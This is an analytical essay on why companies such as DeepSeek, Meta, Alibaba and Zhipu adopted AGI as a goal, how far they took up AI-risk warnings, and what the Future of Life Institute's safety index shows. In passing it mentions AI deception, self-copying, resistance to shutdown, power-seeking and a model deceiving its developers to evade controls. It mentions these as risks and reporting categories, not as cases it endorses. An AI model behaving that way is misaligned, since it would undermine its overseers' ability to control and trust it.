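Liang Wenfeng talked to DeepSeek's investors for four hours without mentioning the dangers of AGI, ChinaTalk noted, and apparently none of the investors asked about them. Yet he was describing models that would keep learning and help build their successors, which is close to what AI-risk writers fear most. He also seemed to assume that future AI systems, eventually including AGI, would be open. Liang may never have come across Sutskever's argument that openness could help unscrupulous people build unsafe AI, or he may have seen no reason to raise it with people about to invest. But Altman made safety part of his pitch for OpenAI to Musk in 2015, so founders who care about the subject do sometimes raise it with backers.

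Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed technology conference in 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, quotes his prediction that freeing people from all work would "shake society to its core". Chen was worried about unemployment, which people might expect from machines that can do every job. His colleagues' silence is hard to interpret, because Beijing reportedly instructed DeepSeek in early 2025 not to speak to the media without approval.

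Mark Zuckerberg has talked about danger more often, but mostly about who might control powerful AI. In a 2024 podcast interview, after Meta had taken up AGI, he said he stayed up at night worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI". He thought concern about biological weapons made sense, but he put deception by AI systems among the "longer-term theoretical risks".

Zuckerberg was somewhat more cautious in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Fortune (2025) treated this as a caveat to Meta's new aims. It was also a change of position, since a year earlier he had argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them.

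By August 2026, Zuckerberg was complaining about people who warn about AI. In an essay that month, he found it surprising that talk from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". He couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. This is a fair question for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman's answer in 2015 was that somebody would build it anyway. But Zuckerberg was describing a fear that people would become unnecessary, which is different from fearing that they would lose control.

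The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. The objection is a good one, because a balance of power might protect people from one another but would do little if everyone's agents stopped doing what their owners wanted. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg clearly knows the AI safety community's arguments, but he has put more effort into answering them than adopting them.

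Zhipu's leaders have gone much further. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute looked for signatures at nine companies and found that no other leader had signed, though fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

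Zhang could build AGI while opposing superintelligence for now without contradicting himself, although Tang has said the company's research also concerns superintelligence. Zhipu told the institute that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but hadn't published one. Signing had few consequences for Zhang, since nobody expected the ban to pass soon, but it suggests that he has at least some worries about AI.

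Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public, which makes them more typical of Chinese companies than Zhang is. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of what visitors heard at that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying regulations and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people at the conference argued that American restrictions on chips made matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing.

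The same visitors found that Chinese laboratories think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as something godlike. People who expect a very capable worker have less reason to fear losing control than people who expect Bostrom's superintelligence. Some Chinese companies may therefore have adopted a more modest goal than OpenAI's under the same name, and the warnings may have seemed irrelevant to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Eddie Wu of Alibaba promised a self-improving superintelligence and was still optimistic about it.

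### What companies have promised and tested

In May 2024, AI companies at a summit in Seoul made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing severe risks from its models. Meta, Zhipu, Microsoft and Amazon signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. DeepSeek was still little known outside China, so its absence may have had more to do with who was invited than with its views.

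Signing meant little by itself, because two years later Zhipu still hadn't published a framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all signed a set of Chinese commitments to be more open about their models' limits and to prepare for security incidents. One expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called such promises "generic and used only as a reference".

Meta did publish a framework, and revised it in April 2026. The new version covers loss of control, with two scenarios in which important control mechanisms fail. It also mentions models that copy themselves or acquire resources on their own, but doesn't commit Meta to testing for this. Meta promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down and avoid seeking power. Power-seeking and resistance to shutdown are standard worries in AI-risk writing, and a company worried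 only about lawsuits over bomb recipes would be unlikely to have thought of them.

Meta weakened the framework in the same revision. The earlier version required the company to stop work on a model that reached the most serious risk level, but the new one allows work to continue "with mitigations".

The framework has affected at least one release. Meta tested its Muse Spark model without safeguards and couldn't rule out that it would substantially help someone make or release a chemical or biological weapon. Meta therefore rated the unprotected model "high risk" in this area, added safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Its reliance on safeguards gave Meta a good reason not to let people download Muse Spark, because anyone with a copy can try to train them out.

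Meta also had a commercial reason, since it had seen DeepSeek build its first general language model by copying the design of Llama. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg announced that Meta was releasing another model, Muse Glimmer, for download and would release a version of Muse Spark 1.2 the same way within weeks. The announcement came with an essay about giving superintelligence to everyone, so the policy seems to have followed Zuckerberg's wider argument at least as much as any test result, though Meta may have found a way to make the Muse Spark version safe enough. He also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, which the institute's reviewers had criticised the framework for lacking.

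DeepSeek has published much less. The institute found no mention of tests for biological or cyber risks in the documentation for DeepSeek's V4 model. DeepSeek did report safety tests for an earlier model, R1, in a 2025 paper in Nature, where it also warned that people could misuse the model by tricking it into giving dangerous instructions. Zhipu reported how well its GLM-5 model found software vulnerabilities, but presented this as an achievement rather than a risk.

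### How the late adopters compare

The most recent edition of the index allows a rough comparison with the laboratories whose founders worried about AI risk. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

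| Company | Founder worried about AI risk | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | D- | F | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | C- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | C- | F | 0.87 |
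| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | F | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average about 2.3, and the four late adopters about 0.9. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between those three and everyone else. The gap is consistent with Manheim's claim that people worried about AI risk brought more attention to safety, at least at the companies they started. Every late adopter failed on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control, and even the best laboratories got only a D+.

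The index is biased toward the views of the AI safety community, to which the Future of Life Institute belongs. Companies get credit on two indicators for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing the superintelligence statement that Zhang signed. The experts also judged whether companies have a strategy for existential risk, which partly tests whether they share the community's beliefs. The index is therefore a better measure of whether the warnings came along with the goal than of how safe the models are. On current harms, which includes performance in safety tests, Zhipu and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

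Companies that publish little also score badly, whatever they do in private. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the questionnaire, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It gave the experts background on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, SoftBank, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Elon Musk's xAI is the main exception to the pattern. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and told jurors in 2026 that it "could kill us all". Yet xAI scored below Meta, Zhipu and Alibaba, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

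Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, rejects both the goal of AGI and the warnings about it, and has said that talk of AGI is "about creating God". Mistral came last in the index. Perhaps companies that expect to build AGI take its dangers a little more seriously than companies that don't believe in it, even when their founders weren't worried about AI risk. This is only a possibility, because Mistral is the only company in the index that rejects the goal.

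### Other reasons to be careful

Recent laws make Meta's framework weaker evidence that the company inherited the worry about AI risk. California now requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from new models and publish summaries of the results, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The incidents that companies must report under California's law include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developers to get around their controls. Meta's lawyers could therefore have asked for a section on loss of control even if nobody else at the company was worried about it. In that case, the AI safety community's ideas would have reached Meta through legislators rather than through the laboratories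 it was imitating.

Chinese companies take a different set of precautions because regulation requires them. Developers must assess their systems' security before release and remove unlawful content, or face heavy fines. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators mainly care about politically sensitive material. No binding national rule deals with the extreme risks of advanced models, so a company could follow every rule and do nothing about loss of control.

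The capabilities of AI models are another reason for caution. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and any company with such a model would have to consider who should use it. Governments were also watching advanced models. That July, news organisations reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on them, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 fuelled an American debate about Chinese models that anyone can download, according to Graylin and colleagues.

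A company's precautions are better evidence of its founders' worries if it took them before it had to. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit and the state laws, when models were far less capable. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. No late adopter is known to have done anything comparable so early.

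Competition has since weakened that promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies didn't, arguing that stopping alone could be counterproductive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar commitments. If competition can weaken the commitments of companies that started out with warnings about AI, a lack of caution at a company that adopted the goal later doesn't prove that it never heard those warnings.

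The order of events at Meta is more informative because the goal came first. Zuckerberg made AGI a goal in January 2024 and was still calling deception a theoretical risk that year. Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of superintelligence, arrived in June 2025, and Meta added loss of control to its framework the following April. The institute's reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude after its leadership changed. Wang and the new laws are both plausible reasons for that change, but neither can explain why Meta had adopted the goal in 2024.

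### China's safety institute

China shows even more clearly that the warnings could spread separately from the goal. In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

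By the late 2010s, concern about catastrophic risks from AI had begun among a small group of Chinese scientists. In 2021 China's science ministry published ethical norms saying that AI should always remain under human control. Xue Lan, a policy expert at Tsinghua University, chaired the body that wrote them. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics joined Western researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes.

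Some of the Chinese experts then wanted an institute of their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised the subject. A month later the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety among their goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become the institute, and the association that emerged linked existing universities, laboratories and government research centres.

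The Western AI safety community clearly influenced Chinese scientists and officials, though some of the scientists were already worried before most of these meetings. Chinese companies, however, mostly learned about AGI from American laboratories' products, papers and former staff. The company leaders who adopted the goal were largely different people from the experts who spread the warnings.

The association has had little influence over the companies. It doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do, and Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly because it wants to join international discussions. By July 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had built up considerable skill in testing advanced models, but Graylin and colleagues saw little sign that it could demand access to a company's model before release. One leading safety researcher joked that Xi Jinping's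 remarks on AI safety at that month's conference "could have been written by me", but Chinese companies were still mostly waiting for rules.

Zhipu may be the exception because it is so close to these experts. It grew out of Tsinghua, which is also the centre of the association. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Zhang and Tang seem the most worried of the late adopters' leaders. They could have picked up their concern from colleagues like Yao, from OpenAI, which Zhipu was trying to match and whose term "superalignment" Tang uses, or from both.

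Companies that adopted the goal late seldom took up the warnings with it. When the warnings did reach them, they usually came later or through other people, and often as a concern about misuse. We would expect this pattern more if the companies were responding to rivals than if they had copied OpenAI's whole outlook. The goal could still have come from laboratories whose founders worried about AI risk, because a company can easily adopt an ambition without the reasons for fearing it. A company's history before it announced the goal is better evidence of where the goal came from than its safety record afterwards.

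## What late adopters can show about a world without AI-risk advocates

The histories of DeepSeek and Alibaba don't show whether Chinese companies would have taken up AGI if the AI safety community had never existed. There is no sign that anyone from that community spoke to DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng or Alibaba's Eddie Wu before they made AGI their companies' goal. But both men announced the goal after the release of ChatGPT, which came from a company that people worried about AI had helped to start. We would also need to know whether somebody else would have built something like ChatGPT without those people.

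### From the warnings to the late adopters

The AI safety community could have influenced Liang even if nobody in it ever met him. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others wrote that machines could surpass people. Their writings and contacts helped DeepMind and then OpenAI get started. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT then led other companies to name AGI as a goal.

The start of this chain is better documented for DeepMind than for OpenAI. Altman also wrote, in the 2023 tweet about Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's funding (reproduced by Smoking Robot), that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and had done more to accelerate it than anyone else. Altman may have been exaggerating. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes another influence on Altman, Thiel's complaint that technology was stagnating, which encouraged him to steer Y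 Combinator towards "hard tech", including AI.

Hagey also recounts that Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the "singularity" and later came to fear it. This makes "a world without AI-risk advocates" ambiguous. If Yudkowsky had remained an enthusiast, he might still have introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and they might have built the same company with less interest in safety. If he had never written anything, they might not have met Thiel at all. Manheim's alternative history removes both the enthusiasm and the fear, so it can't show which of them mattered.

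### Direct and total effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes a cause's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is how much the outcome changes when we change the cause and let everything that depends on it change too. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when we change the cause but hold the steps between the cause and the outcome fixed. As an example of a question about a direct effect, Pearl quotes an American court, which said the central question in a job-discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

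The direct effect of AI-risk advocates on DeepSeek is therefore the difference they made to Liang's decision given that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it's probably close to zero. The total effect also includes the difference they made by helping to bring about ChatGPT, and it could be large. A company with no direct exposure to the advocates is evidence about the direct effect, but the debate over whether the advocates started the race is about the total effect.

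A cause can both raise and lower the same outcome. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also indirectly reduces them by preventing pregnancies, which encourage clots too. A warning about AI might likewise deter some executives who hear it, while also leading to the creation of a laboratory that draws other companies into the race.

*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) describes a version of these measures that suits harmful exposures such as smoking. It compares the actual population with one in which nobody is exposed, so people who never smoked add nothing to the difference. DeepSeek resembles a non-smoker who lives with smokers. Nobody is known to have warned Liang about AI risk, but the company operated in a world where ChatGPT existed.

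### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a company adopts AGI as its goal with probability 0.8 if a rival has already shown success, and 0.2 if not. The probability that such a rival exists by a given date is 0.5 without AI-risk advocates and 0.9 with them. The advocates never speak to the company, so they have no direct effect on it.

Without advocates, the company adopts the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. With them, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The total effect is 0.24, about a third of the probability with advocates.

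The answer depends heavily on the 0.5, which is the chance that something like OpenAI would have appeared anyway.

| Chance of a successful rival without advocates | Chance of adoption without advocates | Chance of adoption with advocates | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

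The company responds to rivals in the same way in every row, so studying the company can't tell us which row is right.

Altman's recollections support a low estimate. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him. Barchart quotes him as saying that he came "very close to not starting OpenAI", because AGI seemed a pipe dream and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. He said the decision was "kind of coin flippy" during 2015. If so few people were willing to work on AGI, perhaps nobody would have taken his place.

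Founders enjoy telling stories about near misses, so this one may be exaggerated. It also casts doubt on the 0.9, because Altman nearly didn't go ahead even though the advocates were already active in 2015. If we lower both numbers by the same amount, to 0.6 with advocates and 0.2 without, the total effect is still 0.24.

The answer also depends on the date we choose. The lead commenter on Manheim's post guessed that AI progress would have been six months to a year behind without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. If so, a successful rival would have been unlikely by the end of 2022 but quite likely by the end of 2024. Most late adopters would then have made the same decisions without the advocates, about a year later.

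The total effect is also smaller for a company that reacts less to rivals. If its leaders want AGI enough to adopt it as a goal with probability 0.7 even without a successful rival, the effect in the original example falls from 0.24 to 0.04. This is why High-Flyer's chip purchases before ChatGPT matter so much, although Liang links the largest of them to GPT-3, which also came from OpenAI.

Credit becomes harder to divide when advocates also influence a company directly. Suppose they talk to its leaders, which raises the chance of adoption without a successful rival from 0.2 to 0.3 and leaves the chance with one at 0.8. Talking alone would raise the overall chance of adoption from 0.50 to 0.55, an increase that Pearl calls the natural direct effect. Influencing rivals alone would raise it to 0.74, and doing both would raise it to 0.75. The separate effects add up to 0.29, but the combined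 effect is only 0.25, because talking raises the chance of adoption only when there is no successful rival, and the advocates' influence on rivals makes that rare. Anyone calculating the AI safety community's share of the blame for the race will have the same difficulty.

### Several companies, one event

DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Amazon and SoftBank all announced the goal after ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence than five independent cases would be, because they were all reacting to the same event, and Alibaba was also reacting to DeepSeek. As a rule of thumb, *n* observations with an average correlation of *r* are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.8, again an invented figure, the five companies would be worth about 1.2 independent observations.

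With more adopters, we could better estimate how companies behave once a rival has succeeded, which is the 0.8 in the example. But even a hundred adopters would not show whether that rival needed the advocates, because we have only one history to observe.

Late adopters would also show little about the 0.2 chance that a firm adopts AGI as a goal without a successful rival. The evidence for that comes from the years before ChatGPT, when Meta and Amazon had plenty of money and AI researchers but didn't name AGI as a goal, and Microsoft did so only through OpenAI. Their behaviour suggests that the chance was low. But AGI also looked less feasible then, so the chance might have risen by 2025 even without OpenAI.

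### Companies that declined or doubted the goal

Looking only at adopters also gives us a biased sample. By 2023, companies had all seen ChatGPT succeed, whether or not they went on to take up AGI. To find out why some did, we need to compare them with companies that could have pursued AGI but chose not to declare it as a goal.

Apple could afford it more easily than almost any other company. It took in $111 billion in the March quarter of 2026, and its board approved another $100 billion for share buybacks, according to Prior (2026), *Incoming Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) CEO John Ternus Positions AI As A Tool*. That April, a few months before becoming chief executive, John Ternus said, "We never think about shipping a technology." He said Apple thinks about how technology can improve its products.

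Ternus has kept to this view in public. Сизов (2026) reports in *Apple не хоче створювати штучний інтелект заради самого штучного інтелекту* that Ternus told Wired in the autumn that Apple didn't want to release AI for its own sake. Asked whether AI agents could make apps unnecessary, he said they might make life much simpler, but that making products was a deeply human activity. He was evidently less worried than Zuckerberg about what AI would do to his business.

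Ternus may want more from AI than his public remarks suggest. *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reports that he privately pressed his colleague Craig Federighi for a more ambitious AI roadmap, though such a roadmap need not include AGI. *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (AppleInsider, 2026) also describes internal battles, but says Apple seems to have kept to a strategy that John Giannandrea set nearly a decade earlier.

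Mistral is a better comparison because its main business is building large models. In April 2024, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called other technology leaders' fascination with AGI "very religious". He said that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). Mensch had attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so he knew of the warnings. He has since softened his view a little. In a January 2026 podcast quoted by Global Advisors, he described AGI as "a north star" for improving systems over time, but said that no single abstraction could solve the problems of a complex business.

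Mensch competes as hard as any late adopter. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety was a cover for his rivals' negligence and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In October he said that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months (Journal du Net 2026, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*). Later that month he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on the most advanced AI (Constantin 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

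Mistral says it was founded in April 2023 to put "frontier AI in everyone's hands". That same month, High-Flyer announced the AGI project that became DeepSeek. Both companies started soon after ChatGPT's release and wanted to build leading models, but only DeepSeek named AGI as its goal. Mistral's example also weakens the argument that a company must promise AGI to attract researchers, although Mistral needed far fewer researchers than Meta and had only just hired its hundredth employee in September 2024.

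If rivalry were enough to make a firm adopt AGI as a goal, Baidu would have been among the first to do so. It had bid for Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, and chatbots that answer questions threatened its search business. It released its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, within four months of ChatGPT's release. But in May 2024, according to NBC Bay Area, its chief executive, Robin Li, told a conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away.

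Geospatial World quotes Li as saying that AI was advancing too slowly for his taste and that work on applications could also improve the underlying models. He later said that AI would be smarter than people in 10 to 30 years, according to Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*. In 2026 he still put applications such as robotaxis first and contrasted China's practical approach with an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as Campbell (2026) reports in TIME.

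All three companies responded to the AI boom with products, but none took up AGI as its main purpose. Rivalry can evidently lead a company to build a chatbot, or even race for the best models, without adopting AGI as its goal. Its leaders' beliefs about AGI also seem to matter. Li thinks it's far away, Mensch rejects the idea as quasi-religious, and Ternus doesn't think in such terms. These beliefs may also be convenient, since a company with a strong business in applications or phones has good reason to say that applications or phones matter most.

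### Why organisations grow alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that rational managers make organisations in the same field more alike as they try to change them. They name three processes that cause this. In the mimetic process, organisations copy one another when they are unsure what works. In the coercive process, they give way to governments or others they depend on. In the normative process, people with similar professional training bring the same ideas to different employers.

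The idea that firms copy one another when they are uncertain fits Alibaba and Meta well. AGI has no agreed test, date or method, so a chief executive deciding whether to pursue it has little to go on except what other companies do. Eddie Wu cited the industry's certainty about AGI, and Zuckerberg adopted his competitors' theory of self-improving AI.

Researchers' shared training could explain the goals of Moonshot, whose founder had worked at Google Brain and Meta, and Yao Shunyu's ambitions at Tencent. It may become more important at Alibaba, which has reportedly hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to work on its Qwen models, according to CNBC.

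Outside pressure may explain some of the companies' safety frameworks, but it explains less about why they took up AGI as a goal, because China's government didn't put AGI in a five-year plan until 2026.

Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history, stresses that fierce competition can make organisations alike without any of these three processes. Chatbot companies compete fiercely, so the similarity of their products doesn't prove copying. But the market hasn't yet forced anyone to adopt AGI as a goal. According to Prior, by late June 2026 Apple's shares had risen 9% that year, while Meta's had fallen 14% and Microsoft's 21%. Copying is therefore a better explanation for the shared goal than for the shared products.

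Powell also suggests mechanisms that a reviewer today might add to the theory, including proselytising and bringing people together to set an agenda. AI-risk advocates did both when they wrote books and organised the conferences that Musk attended. The goal may have spread by persuasion at first and by imitation later. Even if we knew this for certain, we would not know whether the companies would have found someone else to imitate without the advocates.

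### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence is something we would expect under one explanation and be surprised to find under the others.

Early written plans for AGI would be the most useful evidence. If a company without ties to the AI safety community had such a plan before 2015, OpenAI can't have inspired it. A plan from before 2010 would also rule out DeepMind's influence. Among the late adopters, Son's 2010 prediction that computers would surpass the brain comes closest to such a plan, but SoftBank invested widely in other businesses before it invested in OpenAI. A plan made between 2015 and November 2022 would rule out ChatGPT as the cause, but not necessarily GPT-3.

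Early plans would also help estimate the most important number in the worked example. Historians could look for people who tried to start AGI projects between about 2010 and 2015 without the community's help, and find out how close they came to getting researchers and money. Several near successes would suggest that a company like OpenAI was likely even without that help. Altman's memory of people being afraid to talk to him suggests that there were few, but he mostly knew about his own circle in California.

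Internal documents are the best guide to motives. The 2019 emails between Nadella and Scott reveal more about why Microsoft invested in OpenAI than Microsoft's public statements do. Records of Meta's discussions in late 2023 and Alibaba's in early 2025 would be just as valuable. They might contain references to lost researchers, DeepSeek's success, the share price or a book about superintelligence.

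Staff histories can show how an idea could have reached a company, but only if the staff joined before the company adopted it. David Luan at Amazon and the researchers on Zuckerberg's list at Meta arrived too late to have suggested the goal. It would be more useful to know who advised each chief executive in the year before the announcement and where those advisers had worked. If none of them came from DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, a recruit is less likely to have brought the goal, although people at the company could still have picked it up from OpenAI's papers.

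The companies that declined to make AGI a goal could also provide new evidence. If Apple adopted the goal after losing researchers to OpenAI, that would support the rivalry explanation. The conviction explanation would gain support if Li brought his forecast forward because of results in Baidu's own laboratory.
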